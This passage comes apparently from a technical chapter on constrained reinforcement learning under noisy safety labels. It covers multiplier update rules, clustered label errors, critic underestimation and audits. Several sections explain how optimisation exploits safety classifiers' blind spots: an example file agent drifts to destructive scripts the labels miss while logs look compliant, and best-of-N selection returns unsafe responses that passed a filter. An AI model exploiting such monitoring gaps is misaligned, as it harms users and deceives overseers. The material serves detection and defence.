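A cap on λ limits how far the cost penalty can outweigh the reward. With a cap of 10, the reward always has at least 1/11 of the weight, or about 9%. In the Hopper example, false alarms made falling over worthwhile only once λ exceeded about 58, so a cap of 10 would keep the robot hopping.

At the cap, however, λ no longer responds to cost, and the constraint becomes a fixed penalty. λ is then flat in the log, as it would be if it had converged. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to check labelled cost, which stays above the limit if λ is stuck at the cap but equals the limit if λ has settled at a positive value. Logging a second, uncapped copy of λ that doesn't affect training also helps, since its slope still gives the average excess over the limit.

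A cap can also be too low for noisy labels. As calculated earlier, λ has to settle five times as high if the classifier misses 80% of hazards. A task that needs λ = 3 with correct labels would then need 15, so a cap of 10 would not enforce even the loosened limit. Shmueli and Shperberg capped the PID multiplier at 100, and on HalfCheetah it reached the cap in one of three runs. With their settings, a single episode with an excess of 100 is enough to push the multiplier to the cap.

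*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the adjustable multiplier and instead subtracts a fixed multiple of any cost above the limit. By the theory of exact penalties, if the limit is feasible and the multiple is larger than the λ that the constraint requires, the best policy under the penalty also satisfies the constraint.

Suppose a designer uses such a penalty, with a multiple of 2, for the task with a false-alarm floor of 30 and a limit of 25. Labelled cost is always above the limit, so the penalty is

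2 × (30 + 0.97J − 25) = 10 + 1.94J

The 10 is the same for every policy that runs to the end of the episode, so the effective penalty is 1.94 per real hazard. The agent may well learn a sensible policy, which it would not do with a runaway multiplier. But no limit applies any more, and the penalty's constant weight does not reveal that. If the labels always miss a hazard, the penalty does not discourage it, and the weight again stays the same. Caps and fixed penalties thus make training more stable by removing the symptom that would have alerted the designer.

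Correcting the labels mid-run doesn't undo the growth at once. If λ has reached 306 and labelled cost then drops to 5 below the limit, λ falls by 0.175 per update and takes about 1,750 updates to reach zero. Control engineers call this windup. Designers should reset λ whenever they change the classifier, its threshold or the limit.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) attributes the plain update's oscillations to its use of integral control, which makes λ a running total of past cost in excess of the limit.

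Suppose cost is above the limit and falling. The excess is still positive, so λ keeps rising until cost reaches the limit. λ is then at its highest, and it pushes cost well below the limit. λ starts to fall, but by the time it is back at the right value, cost is at its lowest. The agent gives reward more weight again, cost rises past the limit, and the cycle repeats. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle (90°) after cost does.

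A simple model shows how long such a cycle can take. Let λ* be the multiplier at which cost would stay constant, and suppose each policy update changes cost by −(λ − λ*). With η = 0.035 and correct, up-to-date labels, cost and λ oscillate at constant amplitude with a period of about 34 updates. In real training, the policy's response usually adds some damping, so the oscillations may die out.

Late labels make the swings larger. If λ always responds to the cost of the policy before the latest update, each cycle in the model is about 1.8 times as large as the previous one. Labels can be late because human reviewers need time, or because parallel workers collect some episodes with outdated policies. Averaging also causes delay, because a mean over the last five batches describes the policy as it was two updates ago, on average. Averaging labels to reduce noise may therefore make oscillation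 worse.

Changing the step size alone doesn't solve the problem. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but a slow λ can let the policy exceed the cost limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. In the 2020 experiments, larger step sizes made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared. But at a step size of 0.1, a hundred times the moderate setting, λ jumped back and forth between extremes. The agent could then learn from reward only part of the time, and its final return was lower.

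### Label errors that come in clusters

How much λ jumps between updates depends on both the number of label errors and how they are distributed. For example, if α = 1%, no hazards are missed, and a batch has 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each, there are on average 10 false alarms per episode.

If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms in an episode has a standard deviation of about 3.1, and the batch average has one of 3.1/√20, or 0.7. Suppose instead that the classifier flags every step in 1% of episodes and makes no errors in the rest. The average is still 10, but most batches contain no false alarms, and a single flagged episode raises the batch average by 50. The standard deviation of the batch average rises to 22.

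For false alarms that come in bursts of m steps, the variation is roughly √m times the value for independent errors:

| Length of a burst | Typical variation of the batch average |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.7 |
| 10 steps | 2.2 |
| 100 steps | 7.0 |
| 1,000 steps | 22 |

The share of mislabelled steps is the same in every row, so the usual error rates don't show whether a classifier would make λ steady or erratic. The enforced limit doesn't show this either, since it depends only on averages. Reducing a variation of 22 to 0.7 would take 1,000 times as many episodes.

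Errors are likely to cluster whenever their cause lasts more than one step. The file agent's classifier might flag every action in a folder named "legal", or a reviewer might mark a whole episode as hazardous after seeing one bad deletion. Missed hazards can also cluster, though with less effect because hazards are rarer. With 25 hazards per episode and a miss rate of 20%, the batch average varies by about 0.4 if the misses are independent, and by 2.2 if the classifier misses all the hazards in one in five episodes.

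### How noise keeps the multiplier above zero

Random label errors should cancel out in λ only while it stays above zero, because it can't go negative. Suppose the average labelled cost is 5 below the limit, so that λ should be zero. A batch with enough false alarms to exceed the limit still raises λ from zero, but a batch with few can't lower it, so the average multiplier is positive.

Its size follows from a standard result about random walks with a barrier. Let s be the slack, the distance between the average labelled cost and the limit, and let σ be the typical variation of the batch average. Each update lowers λ by ηs on average and adds a random change of about ησ. In the long run, the average of λ is roughly

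(ησ)² / (2ηs) = ησ² / (2s)

With η = 0.035 and s = 5, independent errors give an average λ of about 0.002, which is negligible. If the classifier flags whole episodes, the average is about 1.7. At λ = 1.7, cost has 63% of the weight in the policy update, even though the constraint requires no penalty. With a slack of s = 1, the average would be close to 9.

This calculation treats the slack as constant, but a real agent would respond to the penalty by becoming more cautious. That increases the slack and lowers λ somewhat, but it also reduces the agent's reward. Variation in real hazards between episodes has the same effect on λ as label noise, even if all labels are correct.

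According to the formula, either dividing η by ten or collecting ten times as many episodes per update cuts the average from 1.7 to about 0.17. The smaller step size requires no extra data, but λ then takes ten times as long to respond when the agent actually becomes more dangerous.

### Adding a response to the current cost

The PID rule from 2020 replaces the running total with a sum of three terms:

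λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The plain update uses only the middle term, with K_I in place of η. The first term, the current excess, counteracts the lag by letting λ start to fall while cost is still coming down. In the simple model above, adding this term with K_P = 0.1 makes the swings halve in size about every 13 updates, or every 20 if the labels are one update late. The last term raises λ when cost is increasing, even before cost reaches the limit, and ignores decreases.

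The paper tested these terms with exact costs on simulated robots. When a four-legged robot had to walk to goals under a cost limit of 50, setting K_P to 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of ordinary noise over a wide range of K_I. On all four tasks, the K_P term lowered the total excess cost during training for K_I below 0.1. The third term removed the remaining overshoot on a harder task.

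The first and third terms, however, pass label noise straight into λ. The classifier described earlier flags every step in 1% of episodes, and its average labelled cost is 5 below the limit. Without smoothing, the first term alone would give λ an average of about 7.3 at K_P = 1, compared with 1.7 for the plain update. If the errors were independent, the first term would almost never rise above zero. The paper's method smooths both terms to cope with noisy estimates, which helps but brings back some of the delay.

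Results elsewhere are mixed. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent advantage for PID, and in the battle described above its quick response ruined the policy. On HalfCheetah, PID came closer to the limit than the plain update did when the limit was 5, but earned much less reward when it was 25. PID's performance evidently depends on whether its gains suit the task.

### Estimating disturbances and tightening the limit gradually

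*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). A component called an observer uses recent changes in cost and the current λ to estimate how much the cost trend is changing for reasons other than λ, and the λ update compensates for that. The cost limit also starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly towards d, so λ doesn't have to remove a large excess at once.

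The resulting formula has PID's three kinds of term, measured against the moving limit, and includes PID as a special case. Under a simplified model of how cost responds to λ, the paper proves that ADRC estimates disturbances with less error than integral control. It also proves that ADRC has a smaller lag if the observer reacts fast enough.

The paper compared the three updates on tasks with simulated cars, using several reinforcement learning algorithms, among them PPO and TD3. Each cell gives the share of training in violation of the limit, then the average cost during training:

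| Task and algorithm | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% / 43.4 | 62% / 33.7 | 42% / 29.2 |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% / 43.4 | 70% / 38.9 | 41% / 20.7 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% / 54.2 | 72% / 49.0 | 47% / 30.1 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% / 42.6 | 73% / 41.6 | 71% / 39.7 |

ADRC did best in every row, though the gain on RacecarGoal with TD3 is too small to mean much. These figures cover all of training, including the early policies. Zhang and colleagues report that the final policies for a swimming robot had violation rates of 12% and 14% under ADRC with two algorithms, compared with 38% and 28% under PID.

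Much of the benefit seems to come from the gradual limit. In one test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate rose from 33% to 65% without the gradual limit and to 54% without the automatic adjustment of the observer. PID had a rate of 79%. The method still needs tuning. Changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, although every setting did better than PID.

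None of these experiments included label errors. The observer cancels disturbances in how the policy's cost changes over time, whereas a false alarm is an error in measuring that cost. The formula multiplies the latest change in measured cost by a factor that grows with the observer's speed, so a faster observer would also pass more label noise into λ.

### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. For a single limit on average cost, the weight on cost in the policy update becomes

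max(0, λ + ρ × current excess)

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and an excess of 5, the weight is 1.5. The effect is much like that of the first PID term with K_P = ρ. It therefore damps oscillation for the same reason and passes on batch noise in the same way.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply this quadratic penalty to policies that generate each action by refining random noise in several steps. Reward and λ-weighted cost together guide every step, so an erratic λ disturbs the actions directly. They note that inaccurate cost estimates can make λ fluctuate or drift, and that a λ that is too low lets the agent keep choosing actions with high reward and high cost. The penalty makes the guidance smoother near the cost limit. They report competitive returns with fewer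 violations than earlier methods.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to be safe in every state instead of on average, so they use a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for each state. Ordinary updates make such a network especially unstable, because a penalty meant for one state spreads to safe states nearby, and later updates can erase penalties that are still needed. They combine the quadratic penalty with a target for each state and train the network to match these targets. They report more stable training and better safety and returns than existing methods.

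One version of this approach's constraint requires the discounted sum of future costs to be zero from every starting state. With α = 1% and a discount of γ = 0.99, false alarms make that sum about 1 even if the agent never causes a hazard. The target for every state would then rise by about ρ at each update, without end.

### Why no update rule removes bias

The four kinds of update differ in how they handle swings and random errors:

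| Update | Effect on oscillation | Effect of random label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No damping of its own | Small steps average them out, except near λ = 0 |
| PID | Damps it by responding to current and rising cost | They enter λ directly unless the designer smooths the cost |
| ADRC | Damps it with an observer and a gradual limit | They enter λ through changes in measured cost, more so with a fast observer |
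| Augmented Lagrangian | Damps it with a quadratic penalty | They enter the policy update in proportion to ρ |

Any of these rules can work when errors are independent and batches are reasonably large, but when errors cluster, a small step size or heavy smoothing matters more than the choice of rule.

The choice of update rule doesn't affect the bias, because every rule compares the same labelled cost with the same limit. If λ settles at a positive value, the accumulated excess has stopped changing, so the average labelled cost must equal d. At α = 1% and β = 20%, a limit of 25 therefore allows 19.0 real hazards under all four rules. ADRC can't detect the ten false alarms per episode as a disturbance, because its observer works from changes in cost and the false alarms add a constant error. For the augmented Lagrangian, Cheng and colleagues prove that the quadratic penalty doesn't change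 the optimal policy, so with biased labels that policy is still optimal for the labelled cost rather than the real cost.

When false alarms exceed the limit, the accumulated excess also keeps growing under every rule that includes it. If a designer dropped that term and kept only the response to the current excess, λ would stay at 5 instead of rising to 306 in the example with an excess of 5 and K_P = 1. But the accumulated term removes a steady violation when the limit is feasible, so without it the agent could exceed an achievable limit indefinitely.

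Shmueli and Shperberg prove that if the λ update uses real cost and training settles, true cost is at or below the limit, however biased the cost model is. A better update rule alone can't ensure this. Their two-action example shows that keeping true cost within the limit still requires the labels in the policy update to flag the hazard at least some of the time.

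## When the labels show compliance but hazards continue

In the two-action example, the failure was visible because λ followed the true cost and kept growing. Many systems instead use the same labels to update both the policy and λ. Ji and colleagues, who trained a language model that also reads images, set λ from a moving average of their cost model's scores. If that model wrongly scores a harmful response as harmless, the response goes unpenalized and the error also lowers λ.

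Such misses do the most damage when the error is state-dependent, meaning here that the labels catch some kinds of hazard more reliably than others. Training then shifts the agent's behaviour from the hazards the labels catch to the ones they miss.

### Three actions and a 10% limit

Suppose each episode is a single request to free disk space, and the file agent has three options:

| Action | Reward | True cost | Cost label | Initial share |
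|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the files alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Delete a folder that the user needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.9% |
| Run a script that destroys such a folder | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit is 0.1, so at most 10% of episodes may be hazardous, and the initial policy is exactly at that limit. The labels identify 99% of its hazards and produce no false alarms, which most designers would consider excellent. If the error were uniform, a 1% miss rate would loosen the enforced limit only from 10% to 10.1%.

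The labelled constraint restricts only deletions. Running a script has zero labelled cost and earns more reward than leaving the files alone, so the best policy deletes a folder in 10% of episodes and runs a script in the other 90%. Its reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The labelled cost is 0.1, at the limit, while the true cost is 1.0, because every episode destroys something. The miss rate β has risen from 1% to 90%, although the classifier labels each action as it did before.

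The multiplier λ settles at 0.1, where a deletion and a script have the same reward after the penalty (1 − λ = 0.9). With correct labels, λ would be 1, and the best policy would delete in 10% of episodes and leave the files alone in the rest, for an average reward of 0.1.

### Why every training curve looks healthy

The path to this outcome looks good as well. Assume that λ keeps deletions at 10% throughout, and that each policy update raises an action's share in proportion to how far its value exceeds the policy's average. The required λ is then 1 minus the share of scripts, and training passes through these stages:

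| Share of scripts | Reward | Labelled cost | λ | True cost | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 91% |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10% |

A training log contains only the second, third and fourth columns. Reward rises ninefold, labelled cost stays at the limit, and λ falls and settles. A falling λ normally means that the agent has found a way to earn reward without breaking the constraint, and measured by the labels, it has.

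Other routine checks would pass too. If the designer retests the classifier on the initial policy's actions, it still catches 99% of hazards. A network that predicts future labelled cost has almost no error, since the label for a script really is 0. In analysing a cost model with a blind spot, Shmueli and Shperberg point to recall on the states that the policy visits, and that recall collapses here.

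An early check could miss the problem because the share of scripts grows roughly exponentially at first. Under the same assumptions, the share is only about 3% halfway through the updates needed to reach 45%. Real training is less regular than this. The agent must also try the missed hazard at least once before training can reinforce it, so a policy that never runs scripts would not drift towards them.

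Costs learned from plain comparisons can also make an unsafe policy look compliant by understating the cost of its worst episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* calls this a Type II error.

### When the labels catch a hazard only sometimes

The labels don't have to miss a hazard every time. Suppose the classifier still flags every harmful deletion but flags only some of the scripts. The best policy under the labels is then:

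| Scripts flagged | Hazardous episodes | Reward | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.45 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

When the limit is tight, the agent prefers the hazard with the most reward per unit of labelled cost. At a detection rate of 20%, a script earns 0.9 for an expected labelled cost of 0.2, or 4.5 per unit, while a deletion earns 1 per unit. The agent therefore stops making deletions and runs scripts in half of its episodes. The enforced limit is 0.1/0.2 = 50%, as if the classifier missed 80% of all hazards.

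To predict the enforced limit, a designer therefore needs a miss rate for each kind of hazard the agent could switch to. The overall miss rate on early data mostly reflects the hazards that were common then.

### Choosing the best of many filtered responses

Optimisation can exploit missed hazards without training. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common way of getting better answers from a language model. The system samples N responses to a prompt, discards those that a safety model classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining response with the highest score from a reward model. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response is unsafe but passed the safety model.

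Wachi and colleagues separate two contributions to the risk. Contamination occurs when the filter accepts unsafe responses. Amplification occurs when the reward model then tends to score those responses higher than the safe ones, so the system returns an unsafe response more often than it would by choosing at random from the accepted responses.

Amplification depends on the highest reward scores, not the average. Let A(t) be the probability that a sampled response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. On average, N samples contain N × A(t) such safe responses and N × B(t) such unsafe ones. If there is a threshold t, which may rise with N, for which the first number shrinks to zero and the second grows without limit as N increases, the probability of returning an unsafe response tends to 1. For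 example, if 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, that probability is at least 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

Safety and reward models with high average accuracy can still let unsafe responses through. The paper constructs cases in which both models have arbitrarily small average errors and unsafe responses that pass the filter make up an arbitrarily small share ε of responses. Drawing about 3/ε samples is still enough to return an unsafe response 95% of the time. Similarly, if the file agent drew 1,000 proposals from its initial policy, discarded the flagged deletions and chose the proposal with the highest reward, it would have a 63% chance of running a script.

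In a simulation of this mechanism, 39% of candidates are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. Safe candidates have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With one sample, 2.3% of the candidates the system returns are unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% are unsafe, and the average true reward falls from about 0.79 to 0.20.

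With that many samples, about 80 unsafe candidates are accepted, and the best of them typically scores about 2.6, while the best of roughly 3,200 safe candidates scores about 1.5. Control runs show that the number of samples alone does not cause the unsafe choices. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the reward error for unsafe candidates to 0.2, the same as for safe ones, the rate of unsafe choices fell to zero by N = 32. Picking at random among accepted candidates kept the rate near its starting value.

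### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, the researchers took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 served as the filter. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench project, decided which responses were truly unsafe. The researchers ranked the same accepted responses with two reward models, Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project, and the newer Skywork. The table gives the share of returned responses that were unsafe, and splits the result for 256 samples by cause:

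| Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe response accepted | Unsafe response outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With more samples, the filter nearly always accepts at least one safe response, which should make the system safer. Competition between safe and unsafe responses outweighed that benefit with Beaver but not with Skywork, because Skywork gave safe responses the highest scores more often. The filter made the same decisions in both cases, so the gap of 6.6 percentage points at N = 256 comes entirely from the ranking.

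The effect with Beaver was much smaller than in the simulation, and it was smaller still with another filter, ShieldGemma, where the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. HarmBench's classifier can also be wrong, so these rates measure disagreement between two classifiers rather than proven harm. But another judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed on the direction with Beaver and Llama Guard. Its scores, which penalised unsafe and useless answers, got worse as N grew, while Beaver's own scores improved.

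### What carries over to Lagrangian training

Wachi and colleagues study selection among independent samples from a fixed model, not Lagrangian training. Their theorems don't cover procedures that adjust what they generate in response to earlier scores. They suspect such procedures could amplify filter errors more, but don't show it. Their filter also checks each response separately, whereas a Lagrangian constraint limits average cost and permits some labelled hazards.

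The distinction between contamination and amplification still applies. Hazards that the labels miss in the initial policy are contamination, and policy updates amplify them if they earn high reward. This can happen without a faulty reward model, because breaking the rule is sometimes useful. In the three-action example, the scripts' true reward is 0.9.

The paper's remedy also has a counterpart in training. It limits how far the final choice can concentrate on a few of the accepted responses. Let C be 1 when the system picks at random among them, with higher values for more concentrated choices. If a fraction κ of accepted responses is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one differs from κ by at most

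√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

For κ = 2.5% and C = 2, the chance is at most about 18%, however many samples the system draws. This limits amplification but does not remove the contamination. The cautious method can also increase unsafe responses when the reward model ranks well. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score.

Language-model training often includes a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the initial policy and has a similar effect. If the penalty has weight w, the best policy's probability for each action is the initial probability times exp((reward − λ × labelled cost)/w), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the file agent, w = 0.5 multiplies the odds of using a script, relative to leaving the files alone, by about 6, and the agent uses scripts in 0.6% of episodes. At w = 0.1 the factor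 is about 8,100, and the agent uses scripts in 81% of episodes. Whether the penalty protects against missed hazards therefore depends heavily on its weight, which designers usually choose for other reasons.

### When the cost critic underestimates future cost

Training can also appear compliant while hazards continue even when every label is correct. Many algorithms use a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. If λ depends on these predictions and the critic underestimates cost, the effect is much the same as when labels miss hazards.

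*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a cost critic's errors tend towards underestimation. Suppose the agent can choose among four actions, each with a true future cost of 26, and the limit is 25. The critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. A policy that minimises predicted cost picks the action with the lowest prediction, which is about 20.9 on average. So although the critic is unbiased for each action, on average it underestimates the cost of the one the policy chooses. An update that compares 20.9 with 25 lowers λ, even though the true cost is over the limit.

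The bias can then spread, because critics learn partly from their own predictions for the next step. An underestimate in one state becomes part of the training target for the states that lead to it. Wu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience of earlier policies, because the critic must estimate the cost of behaviour that differs from its data. On two tasks, they compared the costs predicted by a standard off-policy Lagrangian algorithm with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly.

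The proposed repair trains several critics from different starting weights and uses their average prediction plus a multiple of the spread between them. If three critics predict 20, 24 and 28 and the multiple is 1, the cost estimate used to train the policy is about 27. This makes the agent avoid actions whose cost is uncertain. Adding the quadratic penalty from the augmented Lagrangian keeps the policy in a smaller region, where the critics' predictions gradually converge, so the excess caution fades.

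Later work found the same bias outside off-policy learning. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted costs with average costs over 1,000 episodes for PID Lagrangian training and for CPO, which limits the size of each policy update instead of using a multiplier. Both methods consistently underestimated cost across several tasks. To correct this, Gao and colleagues add an extra cost to states that resemble recently visited unsafe ones, and reduce it when the critic starts to overestimate. They report far fewer violations with similar reward.

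Pushing every estimate upwards has its own price. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics can flatten the predicted costs, so the policy no longer learns in which direction safety lies. Their version concentrates the caution where the critic is uncertain and predicts a high cost. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost:

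| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had the highest reward on the three car tasks, but its cost was not consistently lower, and the results varied widely. The paper's nearly 40% cut in cost on CarButton1 is relative to an unconstrained agent. The clearest improvement was in the critic's error in the direction of increasing cost, which on CarGoal2 was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one.

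A critic's underestimate is easier to find than a missed label, because the designer can add up the labels from fresh episodes and compare the sum with the critic's prediction. Setting λ from that sum, as OmniSafe does, removes the critic's bias from the multiplier update, but the policy update still depends on the critic.

None of these repairs helps if the labels miss the hazard. If every script is labeled 0, several critics trained on those labels will all predict a cost of 0, so the spread between their predictions adds nothing. Gao and colleagues' memory of unsafe states would contain no scripts, because they store only states with a positive cost.

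### Noisy margins and wrong dynamics

Errors in a constraint don't always make an agent less safe. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of error separately, using a planner rather than Lagrangian training. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, discards those that violate a constraint, and samples again near the best of the rest.

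The planner had to reach a goal on a plane without entering a forbidden disk or leaving the workspace. Each constraint gave it a margin, the distance to a violation, with negative values for positions beyond the boundary. The researchers ran each version five times:

| What the planner used | Closest distance to goal | Smallest margin to the disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact margins | 0.23 | 0.67 | Reached the goal safely |
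| Learned margins | 0.23 | 0.68 | Reached the goal safely |
| Margins learned from only half the area | 3.31 | 0.61 | Never arrived |
| Exact margins with random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | Never arrived |
| Exact margins, wrong model of its own speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | Violated constraints in 3 of 5 runs |

Random noise probably made the planner more cautious because a plan counts as safe only if its worst step does. If eight equally safe steps each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.35, the worst-looking step appears about 0.5 closer to a violation than it is. The planner also can't reliably exploit this noise, because no route consistently looks safer than it is.

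In the last row, the margins were exact, but the planner applied them to the wrong positions. It predicted a safe path around the disk, but the executed path clipped the disk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, describes the general danger that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. For the file agent, a classifier could judge perfectly whether losing a given file is harmful and still miss the hazard if it wrongly predicts which files a script will delete.

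The test shows that the amount of error is a poor guide to its effect. An agent can exploit an error that is repeatable, makes a hazard look safe and lies on the way to more reward. However, five runs in one simple setting can't establish that noisy margins are always safe or that wrong dynamics are always dangerous. The margins learned from half the area happened to be too cautious, but a network that has to extrapolate could just as well predict free space where there is an obstacle.

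### Warning signs

When reward improves but violations persist, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking λ, the cost advantage and the constraint budget. These checks can reveal a weak penalty, but if all three quantities come from the same labels, they can't reveal hazards the labels missed. The designer then has to look for less direct signs of those hazards.

One warning sign is labelled cost that falls while reward rises. If the agent is already close to the best trade-off between the two, lowering real cost should also lower reward. It is normal for both to improve early in training, while the agent is still learning the task, and in Shmueli and Shperberg's battles, agents trained with a stronger penalty had lower losses and won more games. The pattern is more suspicious late in a run, especially if the agent has just adopted a new kind of action. Rising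 reward can also be a warning sign when labelled cost stays flat, as in the three-action example, where labelled cost stayed at the limit while reward rose from 0.10 to 0.91.

A low multiplier is another sign. At a settled optimum, λ is the rate at which the agent's reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly, so a value near zero means that the constraint barely reduces the reward. That needs an explanation if the designer expected safety to reduce it substantially. One way to test this is to halve the limit in a second run. With correct labels, lowering the limit from 10% to 5% would halve the file agent's reward, from 0.10 to 0.05, but with labels that miss scripts, the reward would fall only from 0.91 to 0.905.

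But λ can also be low because the task doesn't reward hazards. A normal λ doesn't prove that the policy is safe, either. If scripts earned only 0.05 instead of 0.9, the policy would still use them rather than leave the files alone, and λ would settle at 0.95, almost the same as with correct labels. When the classifier flagged 20% of scripts, λ was 4.5 and half of all episodes were hazardous.

The most direct sign is disagreement with a second labeller that uses different information, measured as the share of actions labelled safe by the first labeller that the second labels hazardous. For the file agent, the second labeller could be a program that compares the user's folders before and after each episode, while the classifier reads only the commands. In the three-action example, a perfect second labeller would label hazardous 0.1% of the supposedly safe actions at the start, 11% when scripts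 make up a tenth of episodes, and 100% at the end.

A real second labeller also makes mistakes, so the change in disagreement matters more than its level. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, disagreement starts at about 2% and still rises to 13% when scripts reach a tenth of episodes. Wachi and colleagues' language-model results show the same kind of change on a smaller scale. Their rate of unsafe responses is the rate at which HarmBench's classifier rejected responses that Llama Guard had accepted, and with more optimisation it rose under Beaver but fell under Skywork.

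The designer can find new blind spots faster by sending the second labeller actions that the first one labelled safe and that have an unusually high reward advantage, because training is about to make those actions more common. Estimating how often hazards occur still requires a random sample. The second labeller's labels also have to stay out of training. If they become part of the cost, the policy will start to favour hazards that both labellers miss, and agreement between the labellers will be weak evidence that an action is safe.

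## Measuring label errors and testing the trained policy

Disagreement between two labellers can reveal a new blind spot, but it doesn't show how many hazards the agent causes. To estimate that number, the designer needs an audit, in which a more reliable labeller, usually a careful human reviewer, relabels a random sample of steps.

### Running an audit

Suppose an agent causes five hazards per 1,000-step episode, so 0.5% of its steps are hazardous. The classifier misses one hazard in five (β = 20%) and flags 1% of safe steps. In an average episode it flags 14 steps, four of them real hazards, and labels 986 safe, one of which is a hazard. The designer sees only the 14 and the 986, and proceeds as follows:

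1. Freeze the policy and collect fresh episodes, here 200. The classifier labels all 200,000 steps.
2. Separate the 2,800 steps labelled hazardous from the 197,200 labelled safe, and draw a random sample from each group, say 280 and 3,000.
3. Mix the samples and have reviewers relabel them without seeing the classifier's labels, which could sway them.
4. Weight each audited step by the number of steps it stands for, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. That is 10 for a flagged step and 65.7 for a step labelled safe.
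5. Add up the weights of the hazards in each group and divide by the number of episodes.

If the reviewers find 80 hazards among the 280 flagged steps and three among the 3,000 others, the estimates are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught per episode | 80 × 10 / 200 | 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.7 |
| Hazards missed per episode | 3 × 65.7 / 200 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
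| True cost J | 4.0 + 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 to 7.0 |
| Miss rate β | 1.0 / 5.0 | 20% | 5% to 42% |
| False-alarm rate α | (14 − 4.0) / (1,000 − 5.0) | 1.0% | 0.9% to 1.1% |

The audit pins down α with 280 labels but leaves β very uncertain after 3,000, because the estimate of β rests on three steps.

Even rare reviewer errors can distort the estimate. A reviewer who wrongly calls one safe step in a thousand hazardous would add about three spurious misses and double the estimate. There are so few apparent misses that a second reviewer can check them all with little effort. Hazards that the reviewers overlook are harder to deal with, and they make the estimates of both J and β too low.

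The intervals are also reliable only if the 200 episodes are typical of the policy. If the classifier fails completely in 1% of episodes, there is a 13% chance that none of those episodes is among the 200, and relabelling the sample would not reveal the problem. For a given number of audited steps, it is better to take a few from each of many episodes.

### Why reviewing the alarms is not enough

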